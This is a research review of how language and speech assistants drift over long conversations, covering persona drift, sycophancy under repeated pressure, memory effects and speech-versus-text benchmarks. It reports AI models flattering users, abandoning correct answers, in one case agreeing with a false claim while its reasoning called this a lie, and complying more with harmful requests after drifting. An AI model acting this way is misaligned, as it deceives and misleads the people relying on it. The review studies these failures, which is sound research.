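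The size of the drift in Ding and colleagues' study is uncertain because five judge models disagreed about whether the average gap across sessions was positive or negative. The lapse itself, naming a favourite language, is minor. Newer models also differ widely, as the gap is large for Claude Opus 5 and almost zero for GPT-6.

Software faults can also look like drift. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, investigated an AI agent named Paul that started referring to Paul as someone else after a series of automated status checks. In tests, 15 checks produced no more failures than one, which suggests that repetition wasn't the cause.

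The agent failed because the software sent the persona instructions when a session started but not when it resumed. It failed in 37 of 40 sessions without the instructions and in none of 20 with them. A voice session that resumes after a lost connection could have the same fault, and the user would see only that the assistant had changed.

### How researchers found the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues studied departures from the default assistant in three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They looked at activations, the long lists of numbers that a model computes internally as it processes each token. They found the axis in four steps:

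1. They prepared 275 roles, such as consultant and ghost, with five instructions for each, and 240 questions. Combining every instruction with every question gave 1,200 answers per role.
2. Another language model checked whether each answer actually played the role, and the researchers discarded those that did not.
3. They averaged the activations over each role's answers, and did the same for answers the model gave as its ordinary self.
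4. They subtracted the average for the roles from the average for the default assistant. The result is a direction, which they call the Assistant Axis.

A reply's position along this axis shows how closely the model's activations resemble those of the default assistant. Suppose the activations had only two numbers, averaging (4, 1) for the assistant and (1, 1) for the roles. The axis would follow the first number, because the second has the same average for both. A reply with activations of (2, 5) would have a position of 2, closer to the roles' average of 1 than to the assistant's 4.

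The researchers also found a similar direction when they looked for the main way the roles differed from one another, without using the default assistant's answers. To check whether the axis affects behaviour, they pushed a model's activations along it. In the role of a debugger, Qwen normally still gave its name as Qwen, but when the researchers pushed its activations away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

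### Which conversations moved the models

To track changes during a conversation, Lu and colleagues had three other models, Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, play the users. The conversations covered coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI. They created five users for each subject and gave each user 20 topics, which made 100 conversations per subject, each up to 15 turns long.

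In coding and writing conversations, the models moved slightly but stayed in their normal range. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, they moved much further from the assistant end. This happened with all three models and all three simulated users. The models had no written instructions in these conversations, so the drift can't have come from instructions losing influence.

The researchers then tested how well the content of a user's message predicted the position of the model's next reply. Message content explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in position, but only 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. They conclude that the model's position depends mainly on the latest message rather than on its previous position.

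Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the models near the assistant end. Emotional disclosures moved them away from it, as did demands that they describe their own experience or write in a particular person's voice. Models could therefore drift steadily during a therapy-like conversation only because the user's messages become more personal. The analysis does not rule out an effect of length, though, because a user's tenth message depends on the previous nine. A direct test would put the same message at the beginning and end of conversations about different subjects.

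Practical questions can also bring a model back towards its default. In one example, the researchers had Qwen play a broker selling inside information, which moved it far from the assistant end. After several ordinary questions about how to research investments, it returned to the normal range. It had consistently answered earlier unethical requests, but it then refused to help the user get a fake passport in half of the repeated runs. The same pull towards the default could explain why the characters in Luz de Araujo and colleagues' study faded faster during practical tasks.

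Movement along the axis measures only internal activity, but it was related to harmful behaviour. In a separate test, the researchers gave Qwen various roles, asked an unrelated question and then made a harmful request. The further its first reply was from the assistant end, the more often it complied, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. In a longer conversation about AI consciousness, Qwen was cautious at first but by the end was calling the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind", even though the user had mentioned that relatives were worried. Limiting activity along the axis prevented this when the researchers replayed the conversation.

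These results make it more important to know whether people discuss different topics when they speak than when they type. For the woman with the job offer, changing the subject from rents to her manager could matter more than the length of the drive. Lu and colleagues did not test small talk, which lies somewhere between these cases. In the ChatGPT trial, people who used the engaging voice made small talk more often.

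### Patterns into which conversations settle

An assistant's replies also become part of the context for later replies, so its own habits can build up. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* studied this by having pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. An attractor state here is a stable pattern of behaviour that a conversation settles into regardless of topic.

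The researchers first paired each model with a copy of itself. They converted every reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning and compared where the debates ended. Each model's debates ended in their own region. The distance from one model's region to the nearest other was always greater than the spread within a region, even after the researchers adjusted for topic. The regions also remained when the researchers asked the models to discuss a topic without taking sides.

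When two different models talked, their final replies were on average 24 per cent closer together than when each had talked to itself. Some models moved towards their partner more than others did. On a scale from 0 (the model ended where it would have with a copy of itself) to 1 (it ended where its partner would have with a copy of itself), Claude Haiku averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano 0.67.

Particular habits also spread between conversation partners. Claude Haiku's partners commented more on the conversation itself, and partners of GPT-4o mini, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini Flash Lite used more flattery. In discussions without assigned sides, each model settled at a fairly stable level of support for the topic, so opinions did not simply become more extreme.

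A long spoken conversation might therefore settle into a pattern instead of continuing to drift. But these debates involved only language models, and a person who interrupts, gets bored or asks for directions could break a pattern that two models would sustain.

### Agreement under repeated pressure

Sycophancy is easier to test over many turns because a simulated user can keep objecting to a correct answer. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a mistaken user who objected for up to 25 turns. The model could choose from 24 tactics and had to make a new argument each time.

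Each question in one set of 100 contained a false assumption, and each question in another set contained a stereotype. A judge model scored each reply from 4, for firmly holding the correct position, to 0, for stating the user's claim as true. A score of 0, which Tang and colleagues call a collapse, ended the conversation.

| Model | False assumptions: collapsed by turn 5 | By turn 25 | Stereotypes: collapsed by turn 5 | By turn 25 |
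|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The figures for false assumptions include 2 to 8 questions per model that the model got wrong before any pressure. Claude Sonnet 5 also served as the judge, which could have affected its scores.

The totals show that a five-turn test misses many failures, but they don't show that models become more sycophantic over time, because a cumulative total can't fall. If a model had the same 5 per cent chance of collapsing on every turn, 23 per cent of conversations would have collapsed by turn 5 and 72 per cent by turn 25.

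The risk of collapse fell later in the conversations. With false assumptions, 58 of Claude Sonnet 5's 100 conversations were still going after turn 5, and 20 of those (34 per cent) collapsed in the next five turns. The rate was 21 per cent for turns 11 to 15 and 7 per cent for turns 16 to 20. The other three models in the table also had lower rates in turns 11 to 15 than in turns 6 to 10. The questions left by then may have been the ones on which each model was firmest, so these results don't rule out accumulated agreement, but they don't demonstrate it either.

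What the user said strongly affected drift over the same number of turns. In tests by Tang and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Pro's collapse rate by turn 5 was 50 per cent when the simulated user responded to its arguments and 20 per cent when the user's messages followed a fixed script. Emotional appeals were the most effective tactic. The model's position weakened on 44 per cent of turns that used one, compared with 20 per cent for flawed logical arguments and 22 per cent for plain disagreement. The simulated user chose when to use each tactic, so some of this difference may reflect timing. If people express more emotion aloud than in text, voice assistants could face more emotional appeals.

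*FIGS* also found most failures late in its conversations, which had five user turns. Of the sycophantic failures its judge cited, 6 per cent were in the assistant's first reply and 57 to 63 per cent were in the last two. An even spread would put 20 per cent in the first and 40 per cent in the last two. But the users' flattery, pressure and personal disclosures also built up over the conversation, so the later turns were a harder test.

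Other studies compared several turns with one:

- In *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), which tested medical questions, 7.0 per cent of multi-turn replies were sycophantic, compared with 2.5 per cent of single-turn ones. One of the five models, GPT-OSS-120B, stayed below 1 per cent in both.
- In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), users who stated a wrong opinion over several rounds changed more of the models' correct answers than those who stated it in one. This held for all three models.
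- *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) had the opposite result for models that take in images as well as text. Pressure over several turns reduced sycophancy in the models' written reasoning on every set of questions except one about medical images.

So repeated pressure often increases agreement, but not in every model or kind of task. We can learn little from these experiments about a user whom the assistant never contradicts. The woman in the car adds details that support her view rather than arguing with the assistant for 25 turns, and the assistant has no correct answer to defend.

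### Stored history and memory

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) studied 38 students in the United States who each used a chatbot for their ordinary questions for two weeks, all in one continuous conversation. The average history reached 34,416 tokens, about as much text as a transcript of three hours of continuous talk.

The researchers then gave these histories to five models and asked for advice on ten personal conflicts. They adapted the conflicts from Reddit posts in which readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the person had done anything wrong. They also tested memory profiles, which are short summaries of what a history reveals about the user.

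| Model | Sycophantic replies with no history | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

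For three of the models, the short profile had a much larger effect than the long history it came from, so the amount of context can't explain the difference. The instruction to personalise the reply, which came with the profile, may have encouraged agreement. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) also found that memory carried over from earlier sessions may increase sycophancy. A voice assistant that uses stored memory could therefore be more agreeable from the first minute.

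Length or unfamiliar material may still have some effect. Jain and colleagues also used unrelated conversations of the same length instead of the student's own. These contained nothing about the user, but sycophancy rose by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The researchers also asked two models to explain political issues and had the students rate how closely each explanation matched their views. Including a student's history made the match closer only when the model could infer the student's views from it. Users may contribute a larger share of the words in a spoken conversation, which could give the model more to infer from.

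### Why drift happens

If instructions lose weight as the context grows, drift should increase with length whatever the conversation is about. The early experiment by Li and colleagues fits this prediction, but *ContextEcho* found that real history had a larger effect than filler of the same length. Leins and colleagues describe a related account in which accumulating material competes with the original instruction, making the model less able to follow it. In this account, the content of the conversation can matter as well as its length.

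Lu and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't depend on instructions, which is that training a model to behave as an assistant ties it only loosely to that character. They found that the axis already favoured helpful human types, such as consultants and coaches, in models without that training. On this account, a confession or a question about consciousness can draw out a different character at any point in the conversation.

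Sycophancy may have a separate cause, since training rewards replies that people like. In one *SPINE* conversation, the simulated user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, and held that position until turn 12. On that turn it agreed with the user, although its written reasoning described doing so as a lie.

Tang and colleagues found that the model's reasoning contained the correct position in 50 to 89 per cent of the collapses they analysed, depending on the model and type of question. In those cases the model still had the right answer, so better recall of the conversation alone would not have prevented the mistake.

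### Simulated users and an hour of real talk

At the earlier example's pace of 20 exchanges in ten minutes, 15 exchanges would take less than eight minutes, the 25 in *SPINE* about twelve, and the 100 in *Persistent Personas?* about 50. However, the users in *Persistent Personas?* asked questions from a prepared list and did not react to the answers.

Simulated users also behave differently from people. The simulated user in *SPINE* could never concede, while a real person might accept the correction, change the subject or leave. People who like being agreed with may also stay longer, so long conversations could contain more sycophancy even if the assistant never changed. Experiments with a fixed number of turns leave out the user's choice to stay or leave.

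Ding and colleagues and Jain and colleagues both used sessions with real people, but added their test questions afterwards. They measured how a conversation's history affects one reply to a new question. They did not measure how an assistant responds as a person gradually builds a case against her manager. Their participants were also mostly coding or asking everyday questions in writing.

An hour of talk is likely to mix subjects that the simulated conversations kept apart. A driver might complain about work for twenty minutes, ask for directions to a petrol station and then return to the complaint. That request could bring the assistant back to its usual manner, or the earlier complaints could still affect its next advice about work. Lu and colleagues' results suggest that the latest message would matter most, but those results come from conversations of at most 15 turns with models that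 are no longer among the most capable.

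## Tests of speech models over several turns

Applying findings about text models to end-to-end speech models assumes that the two behave similarly. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption in conversations of two to eight exchanges. These are far shorter than a conversation that lasts an hour's drive, but some of the tests compare the same words in speech and in text, which studies of real users can rarely do.

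### A recorded user and a prepared history

For Audio MultiChallenge, Gosai and colleagues recorded 452 conversations between 47 people and a speech model. The conversations have three to eight user turns each and average about two minutes of user speech, for a total of 15 hours. The speakers followed loose plans rather than scripts, so the recordings contain pauses, rambling and corrections.

For each recording, a speaker tried to get GPT-4o Audio Preview or Gemini 2.5 Pro to make a kind of mistake the researchers had assigned. Once the model made it, the speaker wrote yes-or-no criteria for what a good final reply would have contained.

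The researchers then used these recordings in a fixed-context test. Every model got the same history, with the user's turns as audio and the assistant's earlier turns as text, and produced only the final reply. A language model checked each reply against the criteria, and a reply passed only if it met all of them. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed 54.65 per cent of the conversations.

The test covers four abilities:

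- **Inference Memory:** using a detail the user mentioned earlier, such as a nut allergy, without a reminder.
- **Instruction Retention:** continuing to follow a request from earlier in the conversation.
- **Self Coherence:** staying consistent with the assistant's own earlier facts, opinions and role.
- **Voice Editing:** keeping track of corrections the user makes aloud.

Self Coherence is the closest to sycophancy, because a common way to fail is to abandon a correct answer when the user questions it. But a low score can also reflect losing track of what was said earlier or bad arithmetic. In one example, the assistant tells a hiker to eat 3,000 to 3,500 calories a day and suggests food to match. The hiker then asks to swap the trail mix, energy bars and jerky for fruit, bread and cheese. Most of the models shown make the swap and produce a list that falls well short of 3,000 calories.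 This isn't sycophancy, because the hiker never disputed the target.

### Consistency and minutes of audio

Self Coherence scores were lower in conversations with more user audio. These are averages across all the models:

| User audio in the conversation | Self Coherence pass rate |
|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 33.3% |
| 3 to 5 minutes | 20.0% |
| Over 5 minutes (three conversations) | 13.3% |

Gosai and colleagues measured length in time because the models convert sound into tokens at different rates. At the rate Google's Live API uses, five minutes of audio is 7,500 tokens, less than 6 per cent of a 128,000-token context window. If length caused the fall, it did so long before the window was close to full.

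The evidence that length caused the failures is thin. The long and short conversations covered different subjects and ended with different questions. Someone who discusses a trading plan for five minutes gives the assistant more figures to contradict than someone who asks about it for 40 seconds. Speakers also stopped when the model failed, so some conversations may be long because it took a more elaborate setup to make the model fail.

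The sample is also small. The paper lists 117 conversations for Self Coherence and 83 for Voice Editing, but its percentages fit only if the two numbers are swapped (40.96 per cent, for example, is 34 out of 83). When 83 conversations are split into groups by length, a few hard ones could lower a group's average considerably. Averaging across many models doesn't solve this, because every model received the same conversations.

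Among the other abilities, Inference Memory declined modestly with more audio, while Instruction Retention stayed level or improved. Voice Editing dropped from 17.5 per cent at three to five minutes to 1.2 per cent at five to eight, but the longer group had only four conversations.

The number of turns made no clear difference to any of the four. Turn counts are a poor measure of how much a model has to process. Still, work by Li and colleagues on text models suggests that instructions might lose influence at every change of speaker. If they did, conversations with eight turns should have produced worse Instruction Retention than those with three.

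The kind of instruction did matter. Every model the researchers compared was worse at following conditional instructions, which apply only in certain circumstances, than at following ones that always apply, such as "Keep your answers short". A conditional instruction like "Tell me if I'm being unfair to her", from the woman in the car, may not become relevant for half an hour, and the assistant has to recognise when it does.

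These results also do not show that consistency falls faster in speech than in text. That would require scores for the same conversations as text, sorted by length. If Self Coherence falls just as much in long transcripts, speech does not explain the decline. Gosai and colleagues gave transcripts to several models but published only the overall scores. On conversations that did not depend on background sounds or interruptions, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had a pass rate of 55.58 per cent with audio and 49.87 per cent with transcripts. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning mode on, did better with transcripts, at 45.71 per cent compared with 41.56 per cent with audio.

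### What a prepared history leaves out

In a fixed-context test, an assistant's own replies can't influence its later ones. In the conversation with the woman who has the job offer, saying "That does seem to be the pattern" could make the assistant more likely to say "that makes sense" later.

Suppose researchers recorded half an hour of her complaints, inserted a balanced reply after each, and tested a model on the final turn. The model would have dozens of good answers to imitate. If its own reply was also balanced, this would show that it can follow a pattern someone else set, but not that it would have stayed balanced if it had written all the replies itself.

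Gosai and colleagues suggest that Instruction Retention scores stayed steady because a longer history gave the model more examples of what to do. Reviewers had checked the prepared replies in that history, and the replies followed the user's instructions. These examples could hide an effect of the number of turns.

Researchers have good reason to prepare the conversation history, because the user's next recorded remark may no longer make sense if a model's first answer differs from the one in the recording. Giving every model the same history also means that differences in score come from the models and not from conversations that went in different directions. But if a model's own replies add to drift, a clean history will make the drift look smaller than it is.

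The assistant's earlier turns in the test were also text, whereas OpenAI's Realtime API also keeps such turns as audio. The test therefore omits what could be most of the audio in a real session.

### The same conversations as transcript and as speech

*Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026) directly compares speech and text input, which Audio MultiChallenge does not. The researchers gave six models 354 of the conversations twice, once with the user's turns as audio and once as transcripts. They call the test Omnilingua-AudioMC.

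The transcripts kept the hesitations, false starts and corrections, so the model received the same words in the audio and text versions. Ordinary typed messages would have been worded differently. The researchers also translated the conversations into nine other languages, using synthetic speech for those and the original recordings for English.

| Model | Transcript | Speech | Change, ten languages | Change, English only |
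|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 64.0% | 32.4% | −31.6 points | −24.9 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.0% | 54.4% | −8.6 points | −2.8 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57.0% | 50.0% | −6.9 points | −7.3 points |
| Doubao Seed Lite | 48.4% | 42.4% | −6.1 points | +0.8 points |
| Qwen3.5 Omni | 40.1% | 38.1% | −2.0 points | +0.5 points |
| Qwen3.8 Omni | 60.9% | 60.2% | −0.7 points | 0.0 points |

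The scores are the share of conversations in which the final reply met every criterion, and the researchers calculated the changes from unrounded scores. Of the six models, Meta's Muse-Spark scored highest with transcripts and lowest with speech. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its loss is 28 to 35 points, far too large to be due to the choice of test conversations. The interval for Gemini 3.1 Pro is about 6 to 11 points.

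In English, with real voices, three of the six models lost nothing and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost little. The larger losses in other languages could come from the languages or from the synthetic speech. When the researchers replaced the English recordings with synthetic English, the scores of Muse-Spark and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed by less than one point, so synthetic speech is a less likely explanation for those two, but Qwen3.5 Omni lost 4.5 points.

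How much speech lowers performance therefore depends on the model, and a good score on transcripts doesn't predict a good one on audio. A company that tests its assistant for drift using only transcripts could miss a serious problem if the product takes in audio directly.

The total can also stay the same while results in individual conversations change. Of about 14,000 criteria, Qwen3.8 Omni met 762 only with the transcript and 674 only with speech. Some of these differences would probably appear if the model answered the same transcript twice. The researchers did not repeat the runs, so they can't separate the effect of speech from ordinary variation in the model's replies.

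### Replacing earlier and current turns

To find where the losses arise, the researchers had each model transcribe the user's speech. They then replaced the audio with the model's own transcripts in the earlier user turns, the current one, or both.

| Earlier user turns | Current user turn | Muse-Spark 1.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.8 Omni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Speech | 32.4% | 54.4% | 60.2% |
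| Text | Speech | 52.5% | 60.1% | 60.1% |
| Speech | Text | 38.6% | 57.1% | 60.1% |
| Text | Text | 58.6% | 60.8% | 58.8% |

Muse-Spark recovered about 26 of the 32 points it had lost when it received its own transcripts. These transcripts evidently captured most of what the users had said, so most of its failures with audio must have come from something other than mishearing, such as not using information it could have extracted. However, transcription added a processing step, which may itself have helped.

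In all ten languages, replacing the earlier turns helped both Muse-Spark and Gemini 3.1 Pro more than replacing the current one. This matters for drift because the earlier turns contain what the user has asked for and what the two sides have settled. A model that uses them poorly may fail to follow a request from ten minutes ago even when it interprets the latest question correctly.

The conversations have about five user turns on average, so replacing the history converts about four turns, while replacing the current turn converts only one. Muse-Spark gained 20.1 points from replacing the history, an average of about 5 per earlier turn, which is slightly less than the 6.2 it gained from replacing the current turn. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained an average of about 1.4 points per earlier turn and 2.8 for the current one.

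This division is crude because turns differ in length and importance, but it shows that the result may arise because there is more old speech than new, and not because the model handles older speech less well. Converting one earlier turn at a time would help distinguish these explanations.

If each spoken turn slightly lowered performance, spoken conversations would fall further behind typed ones as they went on, and the argument about voice and drift depends on this. By its own account, the paper does not establish how errors grow with conversation length. Qwen3.8 Omni also had almost no lost performance to recover. Replacing either part left its score unchanged, and replacing both lowered it slightly.

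### Self Coherence compared with other abilities

The appendix to *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* gives separate results for each ability. The figures below are the share of individual criteria each model met, pooled across languages. They are higher than the scores above because a reply can meet most of its criteria and still fail the conversation.

| Model | Self Coherence, transcript | Self Coherence, speech | Instruction Retention, transcript | Instruction Retention, speech |
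|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 82% | 74% | 82% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78% | 77% | 86% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 74% | 76% | 71% |
| Doubao Seed Lite | 71% | 68% | 75% | 69% |
| Qwen3.5 Omni | 72% | 73% | 66% | 64% |
| Qwen3.8 Omni | 80% | 81% | 86% | 86% |

Speech made little difference to Self Coherence in five of the six models. Even Muse-Spark lost only about 9 points on it, compared with 31 on Instruction Retention. This is evidence against the idea that speech in general makes models contradict themselves or give in more readily.

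The test's design could explain part of the result, because the user's turns were audio in one version while the assistant's turns were text in both. A model needs the user's turns to follow instructions and the assistant's earlier turns to stay consistent. In a real session, an end-to-end assistant may also have its own earlier statements as audio, and the test doesn't measure how well it would stay consistent with those.

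The losses in Instruction Retention mainly involve users' spoken requests. A developer's written instructions stay in the context as text even in a voice session, so these results don't suggest that voice makes an assistant more likely to lose them. Muse-Spark, for example, might stay polite and helpful, as its developer intended, but no longer challenge a user who had asked it to.

Together with Audio MultiChallenge, this does not point to a single effect of long spoken conversations on consistency and instruction keeping, the two abilities most relevant to drift. Consistency fell with more audio but was mostly unaffected by the change from transcript to speech. Instruction keeping did not worsen with more audio, but in several models it worsened when speech replaced the transcript.

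### Spoken pressure to change an answer

Neither of these tests isolates sycophancy. *Hearing is Believing?* (Yao, Lakshmikanthan and colleagues, 2026) does, using SYAUDIO, a set of 4,319 multiple-choice questions about sounds, speech, music, arithmetic and moral judgement. After a model answers a question, the researchers apply some form of pressure without adding evidence and check whether the answer changes.

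The table shows how often each of six kinds of pressure made Gemini 2.5 Flash change a correct answer to one of the harder questions about audio clips. The model received the question as audio and the pressure as text.

| Pressure | Correct answers changed |
|---|---|
| Mild doubt about the answer | 5.0% |
| A direct statement that the answer is wrong | 7.6% |
| Strong rejection of the answer | 15.3% |
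| "Are you sure?" | 14.5% |
| Naming a different answer | 9.4% |
| Asking the question with a wrong answer built in | 39.9% |

In the last case, the user makes no objection but assumes something false in the request, for example by asking the model to analyse a recording "about" a topic it doesn't cover. This had the largest average effect across the five models, and it is probably closest to how people talk about their own lives. The woman in the car, for instance, takes it for granted that her manager is hostile when she asks what to do about him or her.

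SYAUDIO has a matched text condition. For the arithmetic and moral questions, the researchers presented the question and the pressure in every combination of text and speech, and averaged the results over the six kinds of pressure.

| Question | Pressure | Qwen2-Audio | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Text | 34.8% | 3.6% | 3.8% | 14.1% |
| Text | Speech | 42.4% | 5.6% | 7.2% | 18.4% |
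| Speech | Text | 45.1% | 4.1% | 6.4% | 18.5% |
| Speech | Speech | 80.2% | 20.5% | 23.9% | 41.5% |

Making only the question or only the objection spoken raised the average by about 4 points. Making both spoken raised it to 41.5 per cent, compared with about 23 per cent if the two effects had added up. Yao and colleagues suggest that a model may retain a spoken question less firmly and give a spoken objection more weight.

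This is the most direct evidence that speech can increase sycophancy, but the size of the increase is uncertain. The measure counts any change from a correct answer, even if the new answer is not the one the user wanted. A model that misheard the follow-up and picked another option at random would be counted as sycophantic. Yao and colleagues checked whether the new answers matched the user's suggestion for two kinds of pressure, both delivered as text. More than 60 per cent matched in 14 of 18 combinations of model, question set and pressure. For GPT-4o mini on arithmetic, however, only 31 per cent did, about what random choice among the three remaining options would produce.

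The study also had no neutral follow-up, such as a spoken request to answer the question again, so it is hard to tell how many answers would have changed without pressure.

The samples also differed in size. In the fully spoken condition, the percentages for Qwen2-Audio and GPT-4o mini are mostly consistent with sets of about 100 questions each. The results for spoken questions with written pressure come from the full sets of 1,319 arithmetic and 1,000 moral questions. A sample of 100 is enough to detect an increase from 45 to 80 per cent, but only if the researchers chose questions of similar difficulty.

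Speaking speed had a weak effect. Yao and colleagues played the pressuring messages at half, normal and one and a half times normal speed. When the speech was slower, models tended to make fewer harmful changes and accept more valid corrections, but there were many exceptions. Background noise from a café or a forest had no consistent effect.

The speed result is a small test of whether the number of audio tokens matters apart from the words. If the extra tokens in slow speech alone made models more agreeable, pressure spoken more slowly should have worked better, but it tended to work slightly worse. However, the pressure was only a sentence or two, so doubling its length added very little to the context, and an hour of slow speech could have a different effect.

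SYAUDIO tests have at most two rounds, an answer and a response to pressure. When the question itself contains the wrong claim, the model responds only once, and the researchers compare that response with its answer to the original question. They did not test longer conversations, where they note that assumptions could accumulate and pressure could continue. The results show how easily a model gives in at one point in a conversation, but not whether it gives in more easily later on.

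### Losing a requested way of speaking

Speech models can also drift in how they sound. In *Style Amnesia*, Lin, Chiang and Lee (2025) asked five models to keep one speaking style throughout a conversation. The ten styles were four emotional tones, Indian and North American accents, louder and quieter speech, and faster and slower speech. Each model had 100 conversations in each style.

These tests were live, unlike those with prepared histories. A simulated user, made from a text model and a synthetic voice, responded to what the speech model said, so the model's earlier replies stayed in the context and could influence later ones. Software judged the style of each of the model's four replies.

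Lin and colleagues measured the loss by comparing the first reply with the other three. If *F*₁ is the percentage of conversations in which the first reply had the requested style, and *F*₂ to *F*₄ are the percentages for later replies, the average drop is:

*D* = [max(*F*₁ − *F*₂, 0) + max(*F*₁ − *F*₃, 0) + max(*F*₁ − *F*₄, 0)] / 3

For example, if a model sounds sad in 90 per cent of first replies and then in 70, 60 and 50 per cent, *D* is 30 points. The formula counts drops but ignores gains, so random variation pushes *D* above zero, and very small values are weak evidence of a decline. A model that succeeded half of the time at every turn would still have a *D* of about 3 points with 100 conversations, if its successes at each turn were independent.

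Many of the drops were much larger. Before each reply in later turns, the researchers also asked the model to state the instruction it had been given.

| Model | Requested style | Average drop (*D*) | Could state the instruction at turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Sad | 65.3 points | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | Indian accent | 49.7 points | 93.8% |
| GPT-4o | Sad | 26.7 points | 100% |
| Gemini Live | Sad | 21.3 points | 97% |
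| Gemini Live | Indian accent | 0 points | 100% |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | Fast | 27.0 points | 57% |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | Sad | 14.0 points | 55% |

GPT-4o mini could always state that it was supposed to sound sad, but it mostly stopped sounding sad, so it still had the instruction in its context and no longer acted on it. Tang and colleagues found a similar gap in text, where models often agreed with a false claim even though their reasoning contained the correct position. Stating the instruction before each reply reduced the loss of style in most of the cases tested.

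Step-Audio 2 mini, an open model, often could neither follow the instruction nor state it. Lin and colleagues found that the instruction received about 8 per cent of the model's attention during the first reply and less than 0.6 per cent during the fourth. Some decline is unavoidable as the context grows, and this one fits the hypothesis that instructions lose influence in longer contexts. The researchers couldn't inspect the commercial models, but those models recalled the instruction almost perfectly, so their loss of style may have a different cause.

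The styles that lasted best were a happy or neutral tone and a North American accent. When Lin and colleagues asked the models only to change their speed or volume, most used these same styles by default. The models were therefore returning to their ordinary voice, much as the text models in *Persistent Personas?* returned to their ordinary assistant manner. As models stopped sounding angry or sad, their words usually became less angry or sad too.

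Most models also followed the instruction less well when it was in the system message, where developers normally put lasting instructions, than when the user said it. Moving the instruction to use a sad tone into the system message lowered the success rate in the first reply by about 30 percentage points for GPT-4o and 50 for GPT-4o mini. A failure in the first reply isn't drift, however, because the assistant never adopted the intended tone.

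The automatic judgements of emotion agreed only moderately with those of human listeners, scoring 0.476 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The score for accents was much higher, at 0.809. Errors in the automatic judgements would make the results for sadness and anger less reliable, but they would not easily explain a fall of 65 points between the first reply and later ones.

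*Style Amnesia* comes closest to showing drift in speech, because the change was gradual, nobody asked for it and the models produced all their own replies. The change took only four exchanges, or about two minutes at the earlier example's pace.

The study does not show that speech causes more drift than text, because it included no typed conversations with a comparable style instruction. It did include a cascaded system, which lost 3 points or less on emotional tone. But that system's text-to-speech program received the style instruction at every turn, so the comparison mainly shows that a system can keep a style when the instruction is repeated.

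### Costs of speech and costs of length

These results fit together only if effects of speech are kept apart from effects of length.

| Result | Speech compared with text? | Short compared with long? | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse-Spark and Gemini pass fewer conversations with audio (*Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?*) | Yes | No | A cost of speech |
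| Qwen3.8 Omni scores about the same with either | Yes | No | Neither |
| Models change more correct answers when question and pressure are both spoken (Yao and colleagues) | Yes | No | A cost of speech, of uncertain size |
| Slower speech slightly reduces harmful changes | No | Only in seconds of audio | Neither |
| Self Coherence is lower with more minutes of audio (Gosai and colleagues) | No | Yes, in different conversations | A possible cost of length |
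| More turns make no difference, and instruction keeping holds steady | No | Yes, with prepared replies | Neither |
| Models lose a requested style within four replies (Lin and colleagues) | No | Yes, in live conversations | A cost of length |

None of the tests shows whether a model's performance declines more over a long conversation in speech than in text. Speech could lower scores by the same amount throughout a conversation, in which case a voice assistant would be less reliable than a text one but wouldn't drift any faster.

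## How to measure the effect of voice on drift

To measure how much voice adds to drift, researchers need to know how much longer people talk than type and how fast the assistant drifts in each case. None of the studies described so far measured both.

### Separating length from modality

Researchers could randomly assign people to converse with an assistant by speech or text, then randomly divide each group in two. One half of each group would stop whenever they liked, so researchers could measure how long people choose to continue. The other half would continue for 20 exchanges, and researchers would measure drift after the tenth and twentieth to compare speech and text at the same length.

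The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose people who type stop after 10 exchanges, and the assistant drifts by 0.02 per exchange. People who speak stop after 20, and the assistant drifts by 0.025 per exchange. Total drift is 0.20 in text and 0.50 in speech, a difference of 0.30, which has three parts:

- **Length:** ten extra exchanges at the text rate add 10 × 0.02 = 0.20.
- **Higher rate:** an extra 0.005 in each of the first ten exchanges adds 0.05.
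- **Both together:** the same extra 0.005 in each of the ten additional exchanges adds another 0.05.

Stopping spoken conversations after ten exchanges would therefore remove 0.25 of the 0.30 difference, while lowering their drift rate to that of text would remove 0.10. Researchers who only had data from groups that stopped when they liked could measure the total difference, but could not separate the effect of conversation length from the effect of drift rate.

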